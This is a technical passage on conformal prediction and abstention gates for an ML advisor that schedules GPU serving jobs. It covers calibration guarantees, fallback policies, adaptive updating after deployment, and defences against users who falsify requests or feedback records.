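With the trained predictor, the gap in the proof makes little practical difference. The median acceptance rate was 78%, so a limit of 5% per decision implies a limit of about 6.4% per executed movement, and the median observed rate was 2.7%. At an acceptance rate of 40%, the same 5% limit would allow 12.5% per executed movement.

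A comparison on a larger set of simulations shows what calibration added:

| Method | Acceptance rate | Violations per executed movement | Range across splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 100% | 8.6% | – |
| Threshold tuned on held-out data | 79% | 3.4% | 2.0–14.3% |
| BOKBO | 80% | 3.1% | 1.8–6.1% |

BOKBO's typical result was close to that of the tuned threshold, but its bad splits were much less bad.

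The gate failed when the noise went beyond the calibrated range. At a noise level of 0.25, above the calibration maximum of 0.20, the median violation rate rose to 8.7%. The acceptance rate also rose, from 78% to 84%, so the robot acted more often when it was less safe. A range check on the noise level would have flagged all of these decisions.

### Limiting silent failures per answer

An operator can control the rate per answer by estimating it directly and allowing for sampling error. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, do this for question answering, but their method works with any measure of doubt:

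1. Choose $K$ possible limits before seeing the calibration outcomes.
2. For each limit, count the calibration cases the system would answer and the failures among them.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, with an error probability of $\delta/K$.
4. Use the loosest limit whose bound is at or below the target. If there is none, always abstain.

If the cases are independent, the number of failures among the answered ones follows a binomial distribution, which gives an exact bound on the failure rate. Each of the $K$ bounds is wrong with probability at most $\delta/K$, so all $K$ hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. When they do, the true failure rate per answer is within the target for whichever limit the operator selects.

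This needs more data than conformal risk control, which can work with 19 calibration runs at a 5% target. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate under a single limit is below 5% takes 59 answered cases, even if none of them fail. Choosing among ten limits raises this to 104. Hoeffding's bound, a simpler one that Dong and Shinnou also offer, would need 1,060 for the same choice.

If OmniPilot's 65 benchmark cells are the independent cases, they are too few to certify a 5% rate with ten possible limits, however well the advisor performs.

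Dong and Shinnou say they assume exchangeability, but their proof uses independence, which is a stronger assumption. Their printed algorithm takes its limits from the calibration scores and doesn't divide $\delta$ by $K$, so their theorem doesn't cover it. An operator should follow the four steps above instead.

A scheduler with a low failure rate may still abstain too often. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* therefore jointly bounds the risk per answer, the acceptance rate and the overall utility, including the penalty for abstaining. An operator could use the utility bound to check whether the gate is worth having.

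### Fixed rules as fallbacks

Under the cost rule, the right number of abstentions depends as much on the fallback as on the advisor. Balamurugan and Bush compared OmniPilot with several simple policies on 66 familiar workload cells, and an operator could use any of these policies as a fallback:

| Policy | Best configuration chosen | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| OmniPilot | 92% | 0.006 |
| Cheapest configuration that fits | 91% | 0.010 |
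| Nearest past workload cell | 70% | 0.722 |
| Fixed recipe: H100 with FP8 | 42% | 1.651 |
| GPU count set by model size | 80% | 1.970 |

The difference between OmniPilot and the cheapest-fit rule is about one cell out of 66. If the advisor fell back on that rule for 23% of requests, and the flagged requests were no different from the rest, mean regret would rise only from 0.006 to 0.007. It would rise to 0.38 if the fallback were the H100 recipe.

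Flagged requests should be harder than average, which is the reason for flagging them. But with the H100 recipe as the fallback, abstaining would reduce regret only if the advisor's mean regret on flagged requests were higher than the recipe's. If the recipe's mean regret is the same on flagged requests as on others, the advisor's would have to be about 275 times its usual value. Balamurugan and Bush didn't test their fallback, so neither mean regret is known for flagged requests.

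A fallback's success rate can be misleading. The rule based on model size finds the best configuration almost twice as often as the H100 recipe, but its regret is higher because each mistake adds about 10 units of regret on average, compared with about 3 for the recipe.

The cheapest-fit rule also benefits from a utility function that favours cheap hardware, so it may be a poor fallback for an operator who cares more about speed. The rule can't choose a precision or predict when the cache will be full, so it may choose badly on some of the requests where the advisor would help most.

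### Measurement as a fallback

A trial measurement avoids relying on a fixed rule, but it uses GPU time. Under the cost rule, running one is justified only if the expected improvement in the final choice is worth more than that GPU time. A measurement that can't change the recommendation has no value for that decision, however uncertain the prediction is.

OmniPilot includes a component that estimates the value of a measurement before launch, with a budget of 0.2 node-hours for trials. It simulates possible results and checks whether they would lead to a better choice. But the current version narrows the band after each simulated result without moving the prediction. In one example, a simulated throughput of 37,009 tokens per second left the prediction at 29,849. The ranking never changes, so the estimated value of every measurement is zero. Balamurugan and Bush acknowledge this flaw and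 say fixing it would require updating the prediction too.

*GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies measurement as a fallback when searching for faster GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU. A language model reads a reference kernel and a candidate, then assigns probabilities to eight ranges of speedup. Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. The idea is to accept confident forecasts and measure the other candidates on a real GPU.

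More confident forecasts tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-20B's most confident forecasts were off by less than 0.5 times the reference speed on average, and its least confident by more than 2 times. Further training that rewarded only predicting the correct range weakened this relationship. Adding a reward for accurate probabilities made it stronger than in the original model.

The probabilities were still too unreliable to use directly in the cost rule. Of the four untrained models, Gemini-3 Flash ranked the kernels best, but its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. An operator would have to set the confidence limit from measured errors.

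Khan and colleagues also tested using the forecasts to choose which kernels to measure. Measuring the 5% that GPT-OSS-20B ranked highest recovered 77% of the best available speedup, and measuring half recovered 94%. They then ran a full search on six tasks, using the model trained for accurate probabilities. The search generated four times as many candidates as the baseline and measured only the top-ranked quarter, so both used the same number of measurements. It found a faster kernel on three tasks and essentially tied on a fourth. The baseline did better on the other two, by about 5% and 7%.

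This search measured the most promising candidates, whereas an abstaining advisor would measure the most uncertain ones. Khan and colleagues built a version that could measure on the GPU when a forecast was uncertain, but left it out of their main evaluation. Their results support using forecasts to decide what to measure, but don't show that abstaining on low-confidence forecasts improves the search.

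Their timings do show how many abstentions such a system could afford. A forecast took 14.7 seconds on average, while measuring a kernel took 20.2 seconds if it was written in Triton and 152.6 seconds if it was written in CUDA. If a system forecasts every candidate and then measures a share $m$ of them, it saves time only when

$$\text{forecast time} + m \times \text{measurement time} < \text{measurement time}$$

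When candidates are forecast one at a time, the abstention rate must be below 27% for Triton kernels but can be as high as 90% for CUDA kernels. Higher rates are acceptable in practice because a GPU can run many forecasts at once, while timing a kernel requires exclusive use of the GPU. A measurement also checks that the kernel gives correct results, which matters because Khan and colleagues evaluated the forecasts only on kernels that had already passed that check.

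## Keeping the checks valid after deployment

Both checks compare a new request with past runs, so they become less reliable as models, software and users change. An operator can update the band, the gate or the model using data from jobs that have run since deployment. But those jobs are a biased sample of what the advisor could have recommended, and some users may have reasons to distort the records.

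### Outcomes the scheduler never sees

A scheduler measures only the configuration it runs, so an abstention usually leaves no result for the advisor's own choice.

Even when the advisor answers, its underestimates stay hidden longer than its overestimates. It tends to recommend a configuration it overestimates, so the run exposes the error, but it passes over one it underestimates and gets no run to correct the prediction. For example, if a software update sped up AWQ, the 4-bit format that was slow on OmniPilot's cluster, the advisor would probably keep avoiding it.

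The gate keeps more outcomes out of the job records. In the invented counts used earlier, the records would show an error rate of 6.7% instead of the true 9%, because they omit the 30 inaccurate predictions among the 100 rejected requests. An offset calibrated on answered runs remains suitable for answered requests only while the gate stays the same. If the operator loosens the gate, the offset may be too small for the newly admitted requests.

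If a gate is too loose, the silent failures it causes appear in the records when the jobs finish, but the needless abstentions caused by an overly strict gate leave no such evidence. An operator who recalibrates from the records alone may therefore keep a strict gate long after the reason for it has gone.

Fallback runs fill part of the gap, because the operator can compare the measured result with the advisor's prediction for the same configuration. But a cheapest-fit fallback produces results only for cheap configurations, which may not be the ones the advisor would have recommended.

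A better remedy is to try the advisor's choice on a random sample of rejected requests and give each result extra weight. If the operator tries 10 of the 100 rejected requests and finds 3 inaccurate predictions, each counts ten times, for an estimate of 30. The estimate is right on average but noisy. If the true number is 30, ten trials would give an estimate of 10 or less, or 50 or more, about 30% of the time. The sample must be random, since trying only the most promising requests would make the advisor look more accurate than it is.

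Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, apply this idea to an extreme case, where the system never sees the outcome of any prediction it issues. In each round it either predicts or, with probability $\varepsilon$, asks for the true answer instead. It keeps an estimated total reward for every candidate threshold. If a threshold's reward in a round would be $R$, between 0 and 1, the system adds $1-(1-R)/\varepsilon$ when it asks and 1 when it doesn't. The average addition is

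$$\varepsilon\left(1-\frac{1-R}{\varepsilon}\right)+(1-\varepsilon)=R$$

The totals are therefore right on average, although over $T$ rounds the system measures only a fraction $T^{-1/3}$ of the rewards, which is 10% for 1,000 requests or 1% for a million. Expected interval coverage falls short of the chosen level by an amount that shrinks at the same rate. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a better rule for choosing when to measure can't improve this guarantee in the worst case.

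Whether an outcome is observed can also depend on its value. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study the case where the true answer is observed only if it lies inside the prediction set. Stopping slow jobs on a cluster creates a similar problem, because the time they would have taken is never observed. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that earlier methods for partial feedback assume independent draws from one distribution, an assumption that a changing workload would violate.

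### Learning the gate from answered requests

Lee, Jung and Park (2025) avoid that assumption in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*. They study a language model that either answers a question or says it doesn't know. Users mark its answers right or wrong, but nobody learns whether a withheld answer was right. This is called bandit feedback because the system sees only the result of the action it took. An adversary may choose each question after seeing all the earlier decisions.

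For a scheduler, a "wrong answer" would be a prediction whose error exceeds the tolerance, so the method would limit the fraction of answered requests that fail silently.

The algorithm, ExAUL, answers when a confidence score reaches a threshold, and learns which threshold to use:

1. Give each of 1,000 possible thresholds a weight and draw one at random in proportion to the weights.
2. Answer or abstain, and collect feedback on any answer.
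3. Calculate the loss for every threshold that would have led to the same decision.
4. Divide that loss by the total probability of those thresholds plus a small constant, then lower the weights of thresholds with high losses.

Step 3 applies each result to many thresholds because feedback is scarce. If a request scores 0.7 and the system answers it, the system would also have answered under every threshold up to 0.7, so one result applies to hundreds of thresholds. Step 4 corrects for missing outcomes by weighting the observed ones. If those thresholds had a total probability of 20%, the result counts about five times.

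The loss depends on the target failure rate $\alpha$ and a weight $\lambda$, which Lee and colleagues set to $\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ requests. The loss is 0 for a correct answer, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ for a wrong answer and $(1+\lambda\alpha)/(1+\lambda)$ for an abstention. With a 5% target and 10,000 requests, the loss is 0.99 for a wrong answer and 0.059 for an abstention. Abstaining therefore has a lower expected loss than answering when the chance of a wrong answer is above 6%.

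The guarantee follows from a comparison with a threshold that always abstains. Let $A$ be the number of answers, $W$ the number of wrong ones and $E$ the most by which the algorithm's total loss can exceed that of the best fixed threshold. Then

$$(T-A)(1+\lambda\alpha)+\lambda W \le T(1+\lambda\alpha)+(1+\lambda)E$$

$$\frac{W}{A}\le \alpha+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\frac{(1+\lambda)E}{\lambda A}$$

Lee and colleagues prove that $E$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ with high probability. The failure rate therefore approaches the target or falls below it, as long as the system keeps answering a reasonable share of requests.

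Guaranteeing an error rate close to the target takes a lot of data. With a 5% target, 30,000 requests and an 80% acceptance rate, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that at most 14% of answers are wrong. Getting within one percentage point of the target would take about 2.5 million requests. In OmniPilot's history of 500,000 cluster jobs, Balamurugan and Bush could identify only 903 that resembled the serving jobs OmniPilot advises on. With 903 requests, the guaranteed limit on wrong answers would be about 60%.

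Failure rates in the experiments were better than guaranteed but still exceeded the target on harder questions. With a 10% target and 60,000 questions drawn from two collections, GPT-5.4's failure rate was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from the harder collection and 13.8% when four fifths did. Across all the mixes and both language models tested, failure rates were about 16–21% on the harder collection and 5–7% on the easier one. The guarantee, like a conformal band's, applies only to the average over all requests.

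### Adjusting the band after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference updates the band instead of the gate. Susmann, Chambaz and Josse (2023), in *AdaptiveConformal*, credit the original version to Gibbs and Candès in 2021. It widens the band after a miss and narrows it after a hit:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used to compute the current band, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01, so the changes balance when one outcome in five is a miss.

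Suppose the advisor has 99 calibration scores, which stay the same during this short run:

| Request | $\alpha_t$ | Score used as the offset | Result | Next $\alpha_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 80th smallest | miss | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 84th | miss | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 88th | hit | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 87th | hit | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 86th | miss | 0.10 |

The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If $\alpha_t$ falls to zero or below, the band is infinite and can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ never falls below $-\gamma$. Adding up the updates, with $\alpha_1=\alpha$, gives

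$$\text{average miss rate}-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}\le\frac{\alpha+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With the values above, the miss rate is at most 25% over 100 requests and 20.5% over 1,000.

A correct long-run miss rate does not guarantee anything about the error on the next request. Susmann and colleagues give the example of a 50% band that alternates between zero and infinite width, which has exactly the right long-run miss rate but is useless. The step size also matters, since a small one makes the band react slowly to change and a large one makes its width swing.

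OmniPilot's test on five requests outside its feature box shows why a scheduler that uses adaptive updating still needs to check its inputs. Adaptive updating would have given the first request the usual band, which missed the actual value. If the bands had missed for all five, $\alpha_t$ would have fallen from 0.20 to 0, and the sixth request would have received an infinite band even if it was ordinary.

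Adaptive updating can also get stuck when an operator combines it with a width limit. After several misses, the bands may all exceed the limit, so the advisor abstains on everything. Its choices then produce no more outcomes, and $\alpha_t$ stops changing. Trying some rejected recommendations at random would provide new outcomes and let the updating resume.

### A safety monitor under distribution shift

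Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, tested adaptive bands on two simulated racing cars. One drove through hallways using lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and the other drove on a track with other vehicles. A neural network predicted each car's path five steps ahead. A monitor then calculated how much room the car would have beyond a minimum distance from any obstacle, and raised an alarm if that margin was smaller than a conformal allowance for error.

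The researchers then changed the conditions by removing lidar rays, adding noise or putting more vehicles on the track. Each cell below gives the share of real violations that the monitor caught, followed by the share of its alarms that were correct:

| Method | Five lidar rays missing | Noisy lidar | Up to five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
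| Fixed conformal band | 56% / 85% | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
| Adaptive band | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
| Adaptive band with retraining | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

With noisy lidar or more vehicles, the adaptive band caught 6 to 7 percentage points more violations than the fixed band, but many more of its alarms were false. With missing lidar rays, it caught only 56% of violations, no more than the fixed band. Its long-run miss rate was still within the theoretical limits, but a band can be right 90% of the time and fail in the few moments before a collision.

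Retraining solved most of that problem. Lin and colleagues kept the original predictor and trained additional ones on groups of high-error cases, because a single retrained predictor improved on difficult parts of the course but got worse elsewhere.

The guarantee is also looser over short periods. With the paper's target miss rate of 10% and step size of 0.005, it allows a miss rate of up to 20.5% over a 200-step run. As printed, the algorithm compares each prediction with the allowance calculated five steps later, when the outcome is known, instead of the one used to decide the alarm, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to the alarms.

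A scheduler can avoid this mistake by storing the band it issued for each job and checking the result against that band. Delays still weaken the guarantee, because jobs already running can fall outside their bands after $\alpha_t$ has reached zero. In the earlier example, if up to 20 other jobs are awaiting results, the maximum excess in the miss rate over 1,000 completed jobs rises from 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

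Unlike a scheduler, the car monitor can also score every prediction, because it observes the car's path whether or not it raises an alarm.

### Retraining and a larger box

OmniPilot adds a record after every launch and periodically fits a new model. The new model replaces the old one only if its throughput error is no more than 0.5 percentage points higher and it was trained on at least as many runs. Balamurugan and Bush report one update in which the dataset grew from 447 to 460 runs and the error rose from 5.89% to 6.19%, within the limit.

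The higher error may come from the 13 new runs rather than from a worse model. If the error on the old runs stayed the same, an average error of about 16.5% on the new runs would explain the increase. Testing both models on the same runs would show whether the model got worse, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The acceptance rule has other weaknesses. Because it compares each model only with the previous one, ten successive updates could together raise the error by as much as five percentage points. It could also block a useful update after a software upgrade, since removing outdated runs may leave fewer runs than before. It tests only throughput error, so a new model could pass with worse bands or a badly enlarged feature box.

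This update raised the box's limits to a context length of 32,768 tokens and a concurrency of 2,000. The data for these limits came from separate tests, two with longer contexts and two with higher concurrencies. No reported test combined the two maximums, so the new box may include an untested combination.

The paper doesn't quite settle this. It omits the concurrency of the long-context tests and the context length of the high-concurrency ones. OmniPilot's model also has a feature called KV pressure, which presumably reflects demand for the key-value cache. If KV pressure is one of the seven quantities in the box, it might exclude the combination of long context and high concurrency, but Balamurugan and Bush don't list the seven. They also write in the main text that they excluded these test cells from training, but in an appendix that this update included them.

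All four tests used Qwen2.5-7B, but the new limits apply to other models too. A request for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 32,000-token context could now pass the box check because of tests run on Qwen2.5-7B.

An operator could reduce these risks with a few rules for enlarging the box:

- **Require several workload cells.** Raise a limit only as far as the third-highest cell, for example, and require more than one model among those cells. Only two of the test cells exceeded each of OmniPilot's old limits, so on those data neither limit would have risen.
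- **Restrict combinations.** Let a request exceed one old limit but not two until a benchmark has tested both together.
- **Predict each new cell without using it.** Leave the cell out of fitting and enlarge the box only if the prediction is within tolerance.

These rules cause more abstentions. With 65 exchangeable cells and seven features, requiring three cells at two of the limits raises the maximum false-alarm rate from 14/66 (21%) to 18/66 (27%).

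The operator also needs a way to choose which rejected requests to measure. Wang and colleagues built Prom, a tool that flags doubtful predictions. They labelled fewer than 5% of the flagged cases with the correct answers and retrained on those cases, which brought performance close to its level before deployment. Such cases are useful for fitting, but they are too difficult on average to serve as an unweighted calibration set.

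### Manipulated requests and records

Besides ordinary change, the checks may face deliberate manipulation by users who want a larger share of the cluster or want to disrupt it. The simplest method is to make a request look familiar. For example, a user can understate the context length to keep a request inside the feature box. That request is no longer exchangeable with honest ones, so the guarantees on interval coverage and silent failures no longer hold, although the box's false-alarm limit still holds for honest requests. Measuring features directly is safer than relying on what users declare.

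One false record with an extreme value can stretch an untrimmed box as far as an attacker likes, but a conformal band is harder to widen. With 99 genuine calibration scores and an 80% target, adding five false records with huge errors moves the offset only from the 80th to the 84th smallest genuine score. If 24 are added, the offset is itself a false score, and the band can be arbitrarily wide. False records with zero error narrow the band instead, and adding 100 of them reduces interval coverage to about 60%.

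Adaptive updating depends on accurate reports of hits and misses. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) shows that false reports can severely damage its calibration. The update keeps the reported miss rate near its target, so if the target is 20% and someone hides half of the misses, the true miss rate is about 40%. If someone reports more than 20% of hits as misses, the band keeps widening until it is infinite. The paper proposes two defences, filtering out suspicious reports and compensating for their effect. Under corrupted feedback, both gave better calibration and smaller prediction sets than the standard method.

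A flood of unusual requests can overload the fallback even if every check works correctly. If the advisor normally sends 30 of 1,000 requests to trial measurements and an attacker adds 300 that it must reject, the fallback has to run 11 times as many trials. If a gate instead rejects a fixed share of requests, the flood uses up the rejections and doubtful requests from other users get through. The guarantee in Lee and colleagues' study limits wrong answers but not abstentions, and the system abstained often when their simulated adversary began with only difficult questions. Limiting trials per user would contain some of this harm.

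### What robust methods restore

Robust conformal methods widen the band to allow for a limited amount of change. Suppose the probability of any event changes by at most $\varepsilon$, a measure called total variation distance. Interval coverage can then fall by at most $\varepsilon$, so the operator can restore an 80% guarantee by calibrating at a level of $80\%+\varepsilon$. If errors follow a normal distribution, the costs are:

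| Largest change allowed for | Calibration level | Increase in width | Minimum calibration runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | – | 4 |
| 5 points | 85% | 12% | 6 |
| 10 points | 90% | 28% | 9 |
| 15 points | 95% | 53% | 19 |
| 19 points | 99% | 101% | 99 |

At 20 points, the band has to be infinite. Lin and colleagues estimated that the change exceeded 10 percentage points in every setting of their experiments, so no finite band of this kind could guarantee their 90% target. The robust bands they tested allowed for changes of 8 and 3 points, and interval coverage fell below the target.

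The same calculation applies to an attacker who controls at most 10% of requests, provided the calibration records are genuine. A 90% band then keeps overall coverage at 80% or more, but all of the attacker's requests may fall outside their bands.

If the attacker can add false calibration records, the operator can calculate the usual rank for the genuine records alone, then add the largest number of false records they expect. With 99 records, of which at most five are false, the operator would use the 81st smallest score instead of the 80th. The adjustment is small, but it depends on a limit that the operator can't confirm from the records.
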